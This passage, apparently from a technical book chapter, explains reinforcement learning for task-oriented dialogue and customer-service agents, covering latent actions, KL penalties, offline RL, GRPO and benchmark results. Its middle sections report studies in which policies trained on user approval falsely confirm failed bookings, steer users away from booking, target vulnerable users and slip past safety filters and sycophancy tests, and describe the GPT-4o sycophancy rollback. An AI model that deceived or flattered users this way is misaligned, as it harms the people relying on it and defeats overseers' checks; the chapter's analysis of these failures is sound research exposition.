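Zhao and colleagues instead proposed separating the choice of what to say from the choice of words. One network, the encoder, takes the conversation as input and selects a *latent action* z, a code whose meaning the system learns from the corpus without labels. A second network, the decoder, turns the code into words. The version that performed best on MultiWOZ used a code of 10 symbols with 20 possible values each, which allows about 10¹³ combinations.

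The encoder and decoder both learn in the supervised stage. During reinforcement learning, the update is R · ∇ log π(z | c), which changes only the encoder. The policy can learn to choose a different code, but the decoder keeps the grammar it learnt in the supervised stage. This is like choosing among the name dialler's templates, except that the system has learnt the templates itself. The policy also makes one decision per turn instead of one per word, so it is easier to tell which decision led to the reward.

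| Policy | Success | Inform | BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level, supervised | 60.96% | 71.33% | 18.9 | 3.98 |
| Word-level, reinforcement | 79.07% | 80.5% | 1.4 | 17.11 |
| Latent-action, supervised | 57.36% | 67.98% | 19.1 | 4.05 |
| Latent-action, reinforcement | 79.2% | 82.78% | 12.8 | 5.22 |

The two reinforcement-trained policies differ by only about one successful conversation on a test set of 1,000, but their language is very different. When a tourist gave a day and an arrival time, the word-level policy's reply included the train's ID four times and the day twice, then broke off after the word "leaving". The latent-action policy gave the train's ID, route and times in normal sentences and offered to book it.

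The researchers also tried mixing one supervised update into the word-level training for every 100 reinforcement updates. The language improved, but success didn't rise as far. The latent-action policy needed no supervised updates during the reinforcement stage.

Freezing the decoder doesn't prevent drift completely, since BLEU still fell from 19.1 to 12.8. Some of that fall may be harmless, because a reply that gives more information than the clerk's reply shares fewer word sequences with it. But the encoder can also choose combinations of symbols that the decoder rarely received in the supervised stage. Zhao and colleagues suspect this kind of problem in the versions with continuous codes, where reinforcement learning was unstable and often diverged.

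*Pretraining the Noisy Channel Model for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2021) cites evidence that the MultiWOZ scores correlate well with human judgements. This correlation may hold for systems trained by imitation, which all write fairly normal sentences, but not for a policy trained to maximise one of the scores.

### The KL penalty

Another way to limit drift is to charge the policy for moving away from a *reference model*, usually the one from the supervised stage. Write π(x) for the policy's probability of reply x, π_ref(x) for the reference model's, and R(x) for the average reward of that reply. With a *KL penalty* of weight β, the policy maximises

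E[R(x)] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(x) [ R(x) − β log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) ].

Training applies the penalty by subtracting β log(π(x)/π_ref(x)), the term in the square brackets, from the reward for each reply x that the policy generates. The logarithm is a sum over words, so the penalty can also be applied word by word. A word that is ten times as likely as it was under the reference model reduces the reward by 2.3β.

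To find the best policy, add a Lagrange multiplier λ that keeps the probabilities summing to 1, and set the derivative with respect to each π(x) to zero:

R(x) − β log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) − β − λ = 0.

Solving for π(x) gives

π*(x) = π_ref(x) · exp(R(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The best policy multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward. A small β makes the factor very sensitive to reward, and a large β keeps it close to the same value for every reply.

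Suppose a booking system can give three replies. A normal sentence that leaves out some details has an average reward of 0.5, a normal sentence with most details has 0.8, and a garbled list of everything has 1.0. The supervised model gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01.

| Penalty weight β | Incomplete sentence | Good sentence | Garbled list | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
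| Supervised model | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 2.38 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 4.61 |

At a weight of β = 1, training changes very little. At 0.2, the policy mostly moves from incomplete sentences to good ones, as the designer wanted. At 0.05, the garbled list becomes the most likely reply, because it overtakes the good sentence once β falls below 0.2/log 39, or about 0.055. The average reward rises with each row of the table, so a researcher who looked only at reward would choose the worst policy.

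The penalty depends on how improbable a reply is under the supervised model, not on how good its English is. An excellent reply that the model would rarely write is penalized as heavily as equally improbable nonsense, while a common but unhelpful reply receives no extra penalty. The penalty also leaves the scoring program unchanged, so that program still gives the garbled list the highest reward.

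A KL penalty acts directly on what the policy writes, while the supervised updates that Lewis and colleagues used only keep human replies likely. Suppose a policy writes normally half the time and otherwise produces one particular piece of nonsense. Its cross-entropy loss on human replies rises by log 2, about 0.69, however strange the nonsense is. If the reference model would write that nonsense once in a million replies, the policy's KL divergence from the reference is about 6.2, and it grows as the nonsense becomes rarer under the reference model. A fixed reference also limits the policy's total distance from the supervised model, unlike the Cambridge group's trust region around a moving average of the policy.

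### Learning from a fixed corpus

Batch reinforcement learning, which the Maluuba group used for its value network, trains only on recorded actions. The policy is never rewarded for sentences it generates itself, so it can't learn to win with garbled ones. But it is hard to estimate from recorded actions how well a different policy would do. The corpus has many examples of the clerks' usual replies and few of any others, so a learner that relies on its estimates for rare actions can choose badly.

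Ramachandran and colleagues designed the CASPI method for this setting. The automatic scores apply to whole conversations, so CASPI first learns a reward for each turn. The researchers trained 10 imitation models on different parts of the corpus and saved their attempts at held-out conversations throughout training, so that the collection included both poor and good ones. They scored each attempt with a combination of inform, success and BLEU. They then trained a reward network to assign rewards to turns so that, in a pair of attempts, the one with the higher score tended to have the higher total reward.

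In one train booking, the network assigned rewards of 0.06 for asking for the day, 0.13 for offering a train, 0.23 for confirming the booking and 0.02 for saying goodbye. CASPI then trains the policy to imitate the recorded clerks, weighting each action by the total reward from that turn to the end of the conversation. Without discounting, confirming the booking counts about ten times as much as saying goodbye. Plain imitation weights all turns equally, so farewells take up a large share of the training because they occur in almost every conversation.

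The "safe" in the method's title refers to a statistical condition on the new policy:

Pr( V(π_new) ≥ V(π_data) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

V is the expected return, π_data is the policy behind the recorded conversations, ζ is a tolerated shortfall and δ is a small probability. With ζ = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the condition requires at least a 95% chance that the new policy's expected return is no more than 0.02 below the clerks'. It guards against wrong bookings and rude replies only to the extent that the reward penalises them.

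To meet this condition, CASPI limits the KL divergence between the clerks' policy and the new one. Ramachandran and colleagues say the clerks' true policy is intractable to estimate, so they approximate it using only the belief state. They report no values for ζ or δ. Their strongest system on the full task, built on the pretrained language model MinTL, also leaves out the constrained part of training because MinTL doesn't predict dialogue acts. This system's results are evidence for reward-weighted imitation, but not for the safety guarantee.

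CASPI raised MinTL's success from 74.9% to 85.6% and left BLEU almost unchanged (17.9 to 18.0). Its BLEU is probably so much higher than the word-level policy's 1.4 because CASPI increases the probability of sentences that human clerks wrote. *Improving Multi-Domain Task-Oriented Dialogue System with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a smaller gain in success over an earlier system on a later version of the corpus, from 78.5% to 81.9%, while BLEU fell from 18.0 to 17.1. Comparisons between papers need some caution, since *Simulated Chats for Building Dialog Systems* (2020) found that small differences in how researchers insert placeholders significantly affect the scores.

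Policies that learn from human sentences still have an incentive to exploit the score. With little training data, some CASPI policies booked a taxi before the user had given a destination or a departure time. Others wrote long replies that, like the garbled list, included more information than anyone needed, though in better English. Ramachandran and colleagues attribute these long replies to the risk of losing reward for a missing detail.

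When CASPI was trained on 5% of the corpus, it beat an older system trained on all of it in two of the three automatic scores, but people rated its replies as less appropriate. The researchers then had a person compare pairs of replies from 40 conversations and added these judgements to the reward training. This raised the appropriateness ratings to about the older system's level. Only three people did the final rating, which covered 24 conversations, and they judged replies without talking to the system themselves.

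### Mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1

A related problem appeared outside dialogue when researchers trained language models to reason. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) first trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without a supervised stage. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the output followed a set format. Accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

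For the next model, R1, the researchers collected thousands of examples of readable reasoning. People rewrote some of R1-Zero's output in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. Supervised training on these examples made the model much better at following instructions, but its mathematics score was only 59.0%, which the researchers attribute to the small number of examples. After further training, the final model scored 79.8%.

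The examples alone didn't keep the language consistent. A smaller model that had learnt from the same examples gradually began to mix languages again during reinforcement learning. The KL penalty in R1's own training was too weak to rely on for consistency. Its weight was only 0.001, and the researchers replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty didn't keep the model close to its supervised starting point.

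Guo and colleagues added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language to the reward for the answer. In the smaller model, this kept the language stable throughout training. Mathematics scores stayed about the same, and they accepted a slight drop in coding scores to make the output readable.

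## Booking assistants trained on user approval

DeepSeek's researchers could count the words in the intended language, but a booking service has no equally simple way to tell whether customers got what they wanted. Its customers don't have assigned tasks, as users in the Cambridge study did, so their ratings may be the only reward available. Some ratings will be careless, though statistical methods can correct much of that. Sincere ratings from customers who can't see what the system did are a harder problem, because a policy trained on them can learn to announce bookings that never went through.

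### Asking for a rating only when it is useful

Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, looked for a way to learn from callers' ratings without asking for one after every call. Their restaurant policy learnt from scratch, with no supervised stage, but the same reward could train a policy that began with demonstrations. After each call, the system goes through these steps:

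1. A recurrent network compresses the conversation into 64 numbers. The researchers had trained it on 8,565 recorded calls to reconstruct each call from its compressed form, which requires no ratings.
2. A Gaussian process compares the result with earlier rated calls and estimates the probability that this one succeeded.
3. If the probability is between 0.15 and 0.85, the system asks the caller whether she found all the information she was looking for. Her answer determines the reward and joins the collection of rated calls.
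4. If the probability is outside that range, the system uses its own prediction and doesn't ask.

The reward was the same as in the Cambridge group's other 2016 system, with 20 points for success. The system asked about nearly everything at first, then narrowed the range it asked about to its final limits over the first 50 calls.

The probability depends on how much evidence the model has as well as on which way the evidence points. The Gaussian process gives each call a score with mean μ and variance σ², and converts them into a probability of success:

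P(success) = Φ( μ / √(1 + σ²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, the probability is 0.91, so the system records a success without asking. If few rated calls resemble this one and the variance is 3, the same mean gives 0.77, and the system asks.

Over three training runs of 850 calls each, the system requested 454 ratings, or about 150 per run. This was 82% fewer than requesting one for every call.

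To allow for unreliable ratings, Su and colleagues added a noise term to the formula that measures how closely the outcomes of two calls, d and d′, should be related:

k(d, d′) = s² exp(−‖d − d′‖² / 2l²) + σ_n².

The first term makes similar calls likely to have similar outcomes. The parameter s sets the strength of this effect, and l sets its range. The noise term σ_n² allows for random error in the ratings. If 20 similar calls have good ratings and one has a bad rating, the model can treat the bad rating as a probable mistake.

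Between calls 500 and 850, callers rated 90.9% of conversations with this system as successful, compared with 87.1% for a system that treated every rating as correct. The difference is about 2.8 standard errors, but the reported standard errors are the size expected from 1,050 independent calls, so they probably leave out the variation between the three training runs.

The model was much better at recognising success than failure. It judged 2,096 calls without asking the caller. Callers rated 204 of these as failures, and the model identified only 52% of those. The policy therefore received the 20-point bonus for about 98 calls that the callers considered failures. Su and colleagues attribute the missed failures to a shortage of failed examples, which became rarer as the policy improved.

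The noise term also can't correct a mistake that most callers make. In one of the paper's examples, the caller's task is to get a restaurant's phone number and address. He asks only for the phone number, then reports that he got everything he wanted. If many callers forget the address and rate the call highly, their ratings agree with one another, and the model learns to predict success for such calls with high confidence. The 90.9% figure also comes from callers' ratings, so it would include these calls as successes.

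### A booking that fails out of sight

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied an error that any user of a booking assistant could make. (This Williams is not the designer of Microsoft's name dialler.) The error is more serious than forgetting an address, which a caller can fix by ringing back. The assistant in their study makes bookings by sending commands to other software. The user sees neither the commands nor the results, so she knows a booking has failed only if the assistant tells her.

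The policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to follow instructions and behave safely. That earlier training took the place of a supervised stage on booking conversations. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the openings of 12,800 conversations about restaurants, hotels, flights and events. In each one, the user asks for a booking and supplies the details, the assistant sends the booking command, and the software returns an error. The policy then writes the next reply.

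A second copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct played the user and rated the replies. Training repeated this cycle:

1. The current policy continues a sample of conversations, for up to two replies each.
2. The simulated user rates each reply from 1 to 10. The reward for a reply is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability that the rating model gives to each.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations count as having received a thumbs-up, and the bottom sixteenth a thumbs-down.
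4. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) makes the replies in the top group more likely and those in the bottom group less likely.

KTO suits this kind of data because it needs only individual replies labelled good or bad, while many other methods need two replies to the same message and a judgement about which is better.

Selecting only the conversations with extreme ratings lets a rare behaviour spread quickly. Of 160 conversations, the 10 rated highest count as positive examples. If the policy falsely confirms a booking in 3 of the 160 and those 3 get the highest ratings, false confirmations make up 30% of the positive examples. This may help explain why Williams and colleagues saw harmful behaviour within a few cycles, although the policy found new behaviour only through random variation in its replies.

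The trained policy avoided admitting the error by claiming that the booking had succeeded, trying to talk the user out of booking, or asking for more details as if it had never sent the command. Williams and colleagues report almost no problematic behaviour from the original model except in one of their other test settings. Their charts for bookings show a sharp rise in false confirmations and a fall in mentions of the error, but the text gives no percentages. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the conversations for these behaviours, so the rates also depend on how accurately it scored them.

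Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in the conference version of their paper, give the example of a couple who want to celebrate their anniversary at a rooftop restaurant. The restaurant's reservation system is unavailable, and the error message includes an instruction not to provide false information. The trained assistant replies that it has booked their table for 7:30 on Friday.

When the researchers asked the policy to write out its reasoning before replying, it stopped inventing booking details but still didn't mention the error. In one case it gave the reason "Mentioning the error is not helpful". This is weak evidence of a plan to deceive, since written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

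### How the booking record changes the reward

Suppose a restaurant's software rejects a request for a table at 7:30. The assistant can falsely confirm the booking, suggest that the user stay at home, or report the failure and offer another time. The figures in the accompanying table are invented. "Approval" is the probability of an immediate thumbs-up, and "booking" is the probability that the restaurant's records show a booking the user wants when the conversation ends. An honest report has a 0.6 chance of leading to a booking because the user can accept another time.

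| Reply | Probability at the start | Approval | Advantage if approval is the reward | Booking | Advantage if the record is the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your table is booked" | 0.05 | 0.9 | +0.43 | 0 | −0.48 |
| Suggest staying at home | 0.15 | 0.7 | +0.23 | 0 | −0.48 |
| Report the failure, offer another time | 0.80 | 0.4 | −0.07 | 0.6 | +0.12 |

The policy's average approval at the start is 0.47. An honest report scores below that, so training makes it less likely. When the booking record is the reward, the average is 0.48 and only the honest report scores above it. Developers apply the same idea when they test customer-service agents by the final state of the database.

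The record helps less when no booking is possible. If every restaurant is full that night, the false confirmation, the honest report and the suggestion to stay at home all earn zero, so the reward doesn't discourage the false confirmation. The developer also needs to compare the assistant's words with the record, for example by deducting a point when it confirms a booking that doesn't exist. The other two replies would still earn zero. To favour the honest report over the suggestion to stay at home, the reward has to penalise any reply that hides the failure.

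A reward that combines the booking record with the user's opinion can also leave the assistant with an incentive to lie. Under the flight-booking reward that Henderson and colleagues used, when no flight is available, the assistant earns an extra 100 points if the user believes a false confirmation, which it would not earn by reporting honestly.

A large enough gain in approval could also outweigh a KL penalty. Measures of language drift would give little warning, because "your table is booked" is normal English even when no booking was made.

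### When only a few users can be misled

Every booking user is vulnerable because the commands are hidden, but in other settings only some people reward bad advice. Williams and colleagues tested this in simulated therapy conversations. Most users preferred advice that discouraged harmful habits such as gambling or drug use. A minority, whose profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rated it highly when it encouraged such habits.

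Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the policy learnt to encourage them while still giving the others appropriate advice. The reward favours this because a policy that treats the two groups differently can score well with both. An average over all users would barely show the harm.

The profiles made the vulnerable users easy to identify, so the researchers tried weaker clues and now made half the users vulnerable. In one version, the only difference was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The policy learnt the harmful behaviour faster than before, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made the original model more careful. In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, and the policy had to tell them apart as the conversation went on. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

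A booking assistant might similarly learn to lie only to customers who don't check for a confirmation email. The study did not test this, but a company that trains its assistant on ratings and gives it access to customer histories would have reason to look for it.

### Safeguards and standard tests

Williams and colleagues first tried adding ordinary safety examples to each round of training. In the therapy conversations, this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. General examples of harmless answers may be too different from the situations in which the policy is rewarded.

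GPT-4o-mini then reviewed the conversations and removed harmful ones before training. For bookings, it could see the failed command, and its instructions described hiding an error from the user as an example of deception. Filtering stopped the policy from learning to confirm failed bookings, but the policy learnt to discourage users from booking instead. In an example from Carroll's talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a user wants tickets to an international film festival. The assistant warns that reading subtitles through several films can be tiring and suggests trying a shorter film first.

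This reply is harder to catch because it could be reasonable advice if no booking had failed. The filter let many such replies through, and they then served as positive examples. Carroll compares the process to whack-a-mole, since removing one form of manipulation leaves the incentive for others. A more specific check might have worked better. The software logs every failed command, so a reviewer could check whether the next reply mentions the failure. This check covers false confirmations, discouragement and silence, although the researchers didn't test it as a filter.

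An action mask like the name dialler's wouldn't help here, because a language model can word a false confirmation in countless ways. A developer could instead have ordinary code read the booking's status from the record and display it beside the assistant's reply.

Standard tests also missed much of the behaviour. The researchers ran two tests of *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and one of toxic language. The sycophancy tests check whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests one, and whether it praises a poem or argument more when the user likes it. Scores often changed little after training on user ratings. The therapy policy that had learnt to target 2% of users scored no differently from the original model.

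None of these tests includes a failed booking, so a good score is no evidence that an assistant reports failures honestly. Safety training made the results even more misleading, because it improved the therapy policy's test scores without removing the harmful behaviour. Testing on conversations like those in training would be more informative, but usually only the developer has them.

### What the simulation leaves uncertain

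The simulated booking users rated replies under instructions that included the sentence "The user doesn't like errors." Real customers don't like errors either, but many would rather be told that a booking failed than have their plans ruined, and some would check the booking themselves. The assistant was also told that users couldn't see error messages and wouldn't know about an error unless it mentioned one, which made the opportunity to deceive unusually obvious.

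Every booking in the experiment failed, so the policy could earn high ratings by always announcing success, without learning to recognise an error. A real service might fail in 5% of cases. Most of its positive examples would then be true confirmations, which would weaken the direct reward for false ones. But 5% of 160 conversations is 8, and if honest reports of those failures got the lowest ratings, they would make up 8 of the 10 negative examples, so training would still push the policy away from admitting failure.

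The conversations also ended before the user could discover the truth. A customer who arrives at a restaurant and finds she has no reservation may complain, cancel her subscription or stop trusting the assistant, and a reward that included these consequences would reinforce lying less. The researchers tried training on conversations of up to 10 turns, but the training was too unstable to show whether longer conversations increase the harm.

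Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the setting are unrealistic. They set out to show that the behaviour can emerge, and they don't estimate how often it would occur in practice. The evidence for that narrower claim is good. Problematic behaviour also increased in three sizes of another model, Gemma 2, with less tuning of the training settings. A policy trained only to give advice about risky choices also lied consistently about bookings.

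The study had no human users, partly because deploying such assistants could harm people. It cites an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which training on human feedback made language models better at convincing people that wrong answers to factual and coding questions were right. This makes it more plausible that ratings from real users reward deception, though the people in that experiment were evaluating answers, not asking for a booking.

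### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it agreed with users too much. The update's training had included ratings from real users. ChatGPT was a general assistant, and the fault didn't involve false reports about bookings, but the case is still useful because it involved a real product with 500 million weekly users by OpenAI's count.

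OpenAI trained its models in the usual two stages and used rewards from several sources in the second. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

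A small change in the weights on two rewards can have a large effect on which replies a policy learns to give. Suppose the main reward is 0.2 points higher for a candid reply than for a flattering one, while the user rating is 0.4 points higher for the flattering reply. If the two weights add up to 1, the candid reply gets the higher total reward when the weight on user ratings is below one-third. If that weight is even slightly above one-third, the flattering reply gets the higher total, and further training will keep making it more common.

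OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but they included no launch test specifically for sycophancy. The company had also run an *A/B test*, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their responses with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. But the measures in such tests included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the A/B test partly measured the same approval that training had just rewarded. This made it a poor check on whether user approval was a good target.

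Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable user data and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong. The rollout finished on 25 April. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started a full return to the previous version.

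OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also added newer data and changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI published no experiment that removed only the ratings reward. The case therefore supports the concern about training on approval, but it does not show how much of the fault came from the ratings.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results were good. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. For a restaurant booking, that could mean asking for the rating the day after the meal, when the customer knows whether there was a table.

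## Customer-service agents built on language models

Several recent methods for training customer-service agents check the database after a conversation, for example to see whether a booking went through, and use the result as the reward, so they don't need the customer's rating. The agent is a language model that can write to the customer or call *tools*, which are functions that look up an order, issue a refund or move a passenger to another flight. A second language model plays the customer. In studies from 2025 and 2026, the reinforcement stage produced most of the measured improvement in customer service, while the benefit of the supervised stage varied from task to task. Because the reward depends on the final state of the database, an agent that issues the right refund without asking first scores as well as one that asks.

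### Demonstrations and simulated customers

In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Qwen3 at 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. For the supervised stage, they generated about 2,000 demonstrations covering nine kinds of service, with one language model playing the agent and another the customer. In five of the nine, a third model simulated the software, answering each tool call from a small invented database. In the other four, the calls went to real software through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. Human experts and DeepSeek-R1 then removed invalid conversations. Supervised training made two passes through this data in batches of 128, which is only about 30 updates.

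A demonstration contains the customer's messages, the agent's messages and tool calls, and the tools' results. The policy takes all of these as input, but the cross-entropy loss covers only what the agent wrote. If the loss included the other parts, the policy would also learn to write the customer's messages and make up tool results.

The reinforcement stage follows the same rule, in this case because of the policy gradient. The log-probability of a whole conversation is a sum of terms for all its words. The customer model determines the terms for the customer's words, and the software determines those for the tools' results. These terms don't depend on the policy's weights, so their gradient is zero.

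For this stage, Zhao, Wang and colleagues used 165 tasks from τ-bench, the forerunner of τ²-bench. Of these, 115 were in retail and 50 in airline service. Training on one task works as follows:

1. GPT-4o receives the customer's instructions and starts the conversation.
2. The policy replies or calls tools, for up to 30 turns. It samples its words at random according to their probabilities, so that repeated attempts differ.
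3. The attempt earns a reward of 1 if the agent completed the task within the rules, and 0 otherwise.
4. The system makes eight attempts at the same task, and the update compares their rewards.

Twenty-five passes through 165 tasks, with eight attempts each, come to 33,000 conversations.

The original τ-bench score also requires the agent to tell the customer certain facts, such as how many items are in stock. Zhao, Wang and colleagues removed this requirement from the training reward because it made it harder for the agent to learn to use the tools. An agent could therefore earn the full reward for exchanging an item correctly even if it gave the customer the wrong stock figure.

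### Group relative policy optimisation

DeepSeek's researchers introduced *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) in 2024 for mathematical problems. It replaces the value network of actor-critic methods with the average reward from several attempts at the same task.

Start from the policy gradient with a baseline b, for a conversation y about task q:

∇J = E[ ∇ log π(y|q) · (r − b) ].

A good baseline is the policy's average reward on that task. GRPO samples G conversations and uses their mean reward, r̄. Each conversation's own reward is part of this mean, which might seem to bias the update, but

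r_i − r̄ = ((G − 1)/G) · (r_i − the average of the other rewards).

The other attempts don't depend on what happened in attempt i, so their average is a valid baseline. The only effect on the average update is to shrink it slightly, to 7/8 of its size for a group of eight. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, s:

A_i = (r_i − r̄)/s.

Conversations are expensive, so the algorithm can make several updates from each batch. This requires importance weights, as in the Cambridge system, with one weight ρ_i for each conversation. The full objective is

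J = E[ (1/G) Σ min( ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) ] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

At the first update every ρ_i is 1, so the gradient of ρ_i A_i is A_i ∇ log π(y_i|q), the ordinary policy gradient. Clipping matters in later updates. With ε = 0.2, it stops the update from raising the probability of a successful conversation once that conversation is 1.2 times as likely as when the system sampled it, and from lowering the probability of a failed one once it is less than 0.8 times as likely. If a failed conversation has become more likely, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the update can still lower its probability. In practice, programs often compute a separate ρ for each word or word fragment. The last term is the KL penalty, which has a weight of only 0.001 in *MUA-RL*.

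If four attempts at a refund earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes every word the agent wrote in the first and fourth conversations more likely, including any mistake it later corrected, and every word in the second and third less likely, including a correct identity check. But if all four conversations began with the same identity check, the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel, because the advantages in a group always add up to zero. Training then mainly changes what the agent does at the points where the successful and failed conversations differed.

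If a share p of the attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each failure −√(p/(1 − p)). When one attempt in eight succeeds, the success gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. This helps the policy learn from a rare success, but it also gives a lot of weight to a lucky one.

### Why the starting policy matters

Every advantage is zero when all eight attempts fail, and also when all eight succeed. If the policy solves a task with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

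1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

If a policy succeeds at a task 2% of the time, a group of eight independent attempts has a 15% chance of being useful for training, meaning that it contains both successes and failures. At a 30% success rate the chance is 94%, so supervised training that raised a task from 2% to 30% would make useful groups more than six times as common. Tasks the policy nearly always solves also rarely contribute, since at a 98% success rate the chance is again only 15%.

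Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, recorded how often all the conversations in a group had the same outcome and so provided no training signal. They began with supervised training on the 1,580 demonstrations that the MUA-RL group had released, then ran 120 reinforcement updates with 16 groups of eight conversations each. With one of their methods, all eight outcomes were identical in 39% of groups for the 8-billion-parameter model and 31% for the 14-billion-parameter model. If every task had the same 40% chance of success, this would happen in fewer than 2% of groups. The tasks must therefore have differed greatly in difficulty, and many tasks can provide no signal even when the average success rate looks healthy.

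### What each stage contributed

The table shows success rates on τ²-bench from *MUA-RL*. Each figure is an average over four tests of a single trained model.

| Model and training | Retail (114 tasks) | Airline (50 tasks) | Telecom (114 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, base | 41.0% | 12.5% | 19.1% |
| 8B, supervised | 31.4% | 16.0% | 9.0% |
| 8B, supervised then reinforcement | 49.8% | 19.0% | 21.8% |
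| 14B, base | 43.1% | 14.8% | 29.9% |
| 14B, supervised | 53.7% | 24.0% | 23.5% |
| 14B, supervised then reinforcement | 66.0% | 38.0% | 33.4% |
| 32B, base | 50.2% | 23.5% | 24.8% |
| 32B, supervised | 58.2% | 31.1% | 19.3% |
| 32B, supervised then reinforcement | 67.3% | 45.4% | 28.3% |
| 32B, reinforcement only | 61.6% | 41.0% | 28.1% |

Telecom is the best test of whether the training generalises, because the reinforcement stage used only retail and airline tasks. Supervised training lowered all three models' telecom scores, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues attribute to habits specific to the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning then raised the scores above those of the base models, but the 32B model gained only 3.5 points over its base version, or about four tasks out of 114.

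The retail and airline gains are larger and harder to interpret. On the original τ-bench, the 32B model rose from 47.6% to 72.6% in retail. But the training set has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, the same numbers as the τ-bench test sets, so the agent was probably tested on the tasks it had trained on. The τ²-bench versions have different tools and stricter scoring, but they cover the same two domains, so familiarity may explain some of the improvement there too.

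Zhao, Wen and colleagues tested their models on 818 tasks in nine domains and averaged the domain scores. Supervised training changed the average only slightly, raising it from 22.2% to 22.7% for the 8B model and lowering it from 26.6% to 25.4% for the 14B model. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then raised the averages to 34.7% and 42.5%, respectively, across three training runs. Scores from the two studies can't be compared directly, since the untrained 8B model solved 19.1% of τ²-bench telecom tasks in one and 4.4% in the other. In both studies, however, reinforcement learning accounts for most of the gain.

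The reported standard deviations across runs, 0.25 and 0.12 points, are surprisingly small, since a single airline task changes the nine-domain average by 0.22 points. In seven of the nine domains, the second and third GRPO runs of the 8B model differ from the first by equal amounts in opposite directions. In τ-bench retail, for example, the three runs had 60, 58 and 62 successes. Such a regular pattern would rarely occur by chance, so the reported spread needs independent confirmation.

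A supervised stage could prepare the model for reinforcement learning even if it doesn't raise the score itself. Testing this requires a run without that stage, like the one in the last row of the table. In that run, the 32B model scored 5.7 points lower in retail than with both stages, 4.4 points lower in airline service, and almost the same in telecom. The gap was much larger on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use. The base model scored 19.6% there, reinforcement learning alone 19.3%, supervised learning alone 26.0%, and both together 28.4%. The demonstrations evidently taught some tool skills that reinforcement learning on retail and airline tasks did not.

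*UserRL* (2025), which trained agents in eight simulated settings, calls a supervised start essential. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found more mixed results in *Not Every User Says It All*, where they ran GRPO with and without a supervised start while hiding parts of the customer's replies. For a 2-billion-parameter model on booking tasks, the supervised start lowered success from 72.0% to 62.5%, averaged over three runs each. On retail tasks it raised success from 24.0% to 39.6%, but there were only 24 test tasks, so the difference is fewer than four tasks. In single runs on booking tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model did slightly better with the supervised start (77.2%) than without it (74.8%).

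Bao and colleagues suspect that the supervised stage narrowed exploration in the small model. That stage trained the model on only 33 of its own successful conversations, so it could teach few new skills. Calling this stage "essential" is therefore too strong for models that already solve some of the tasks. Supervised training is most likely to help when the demonstrations contain something the model can't discover for itself.

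### Collapse into repetition

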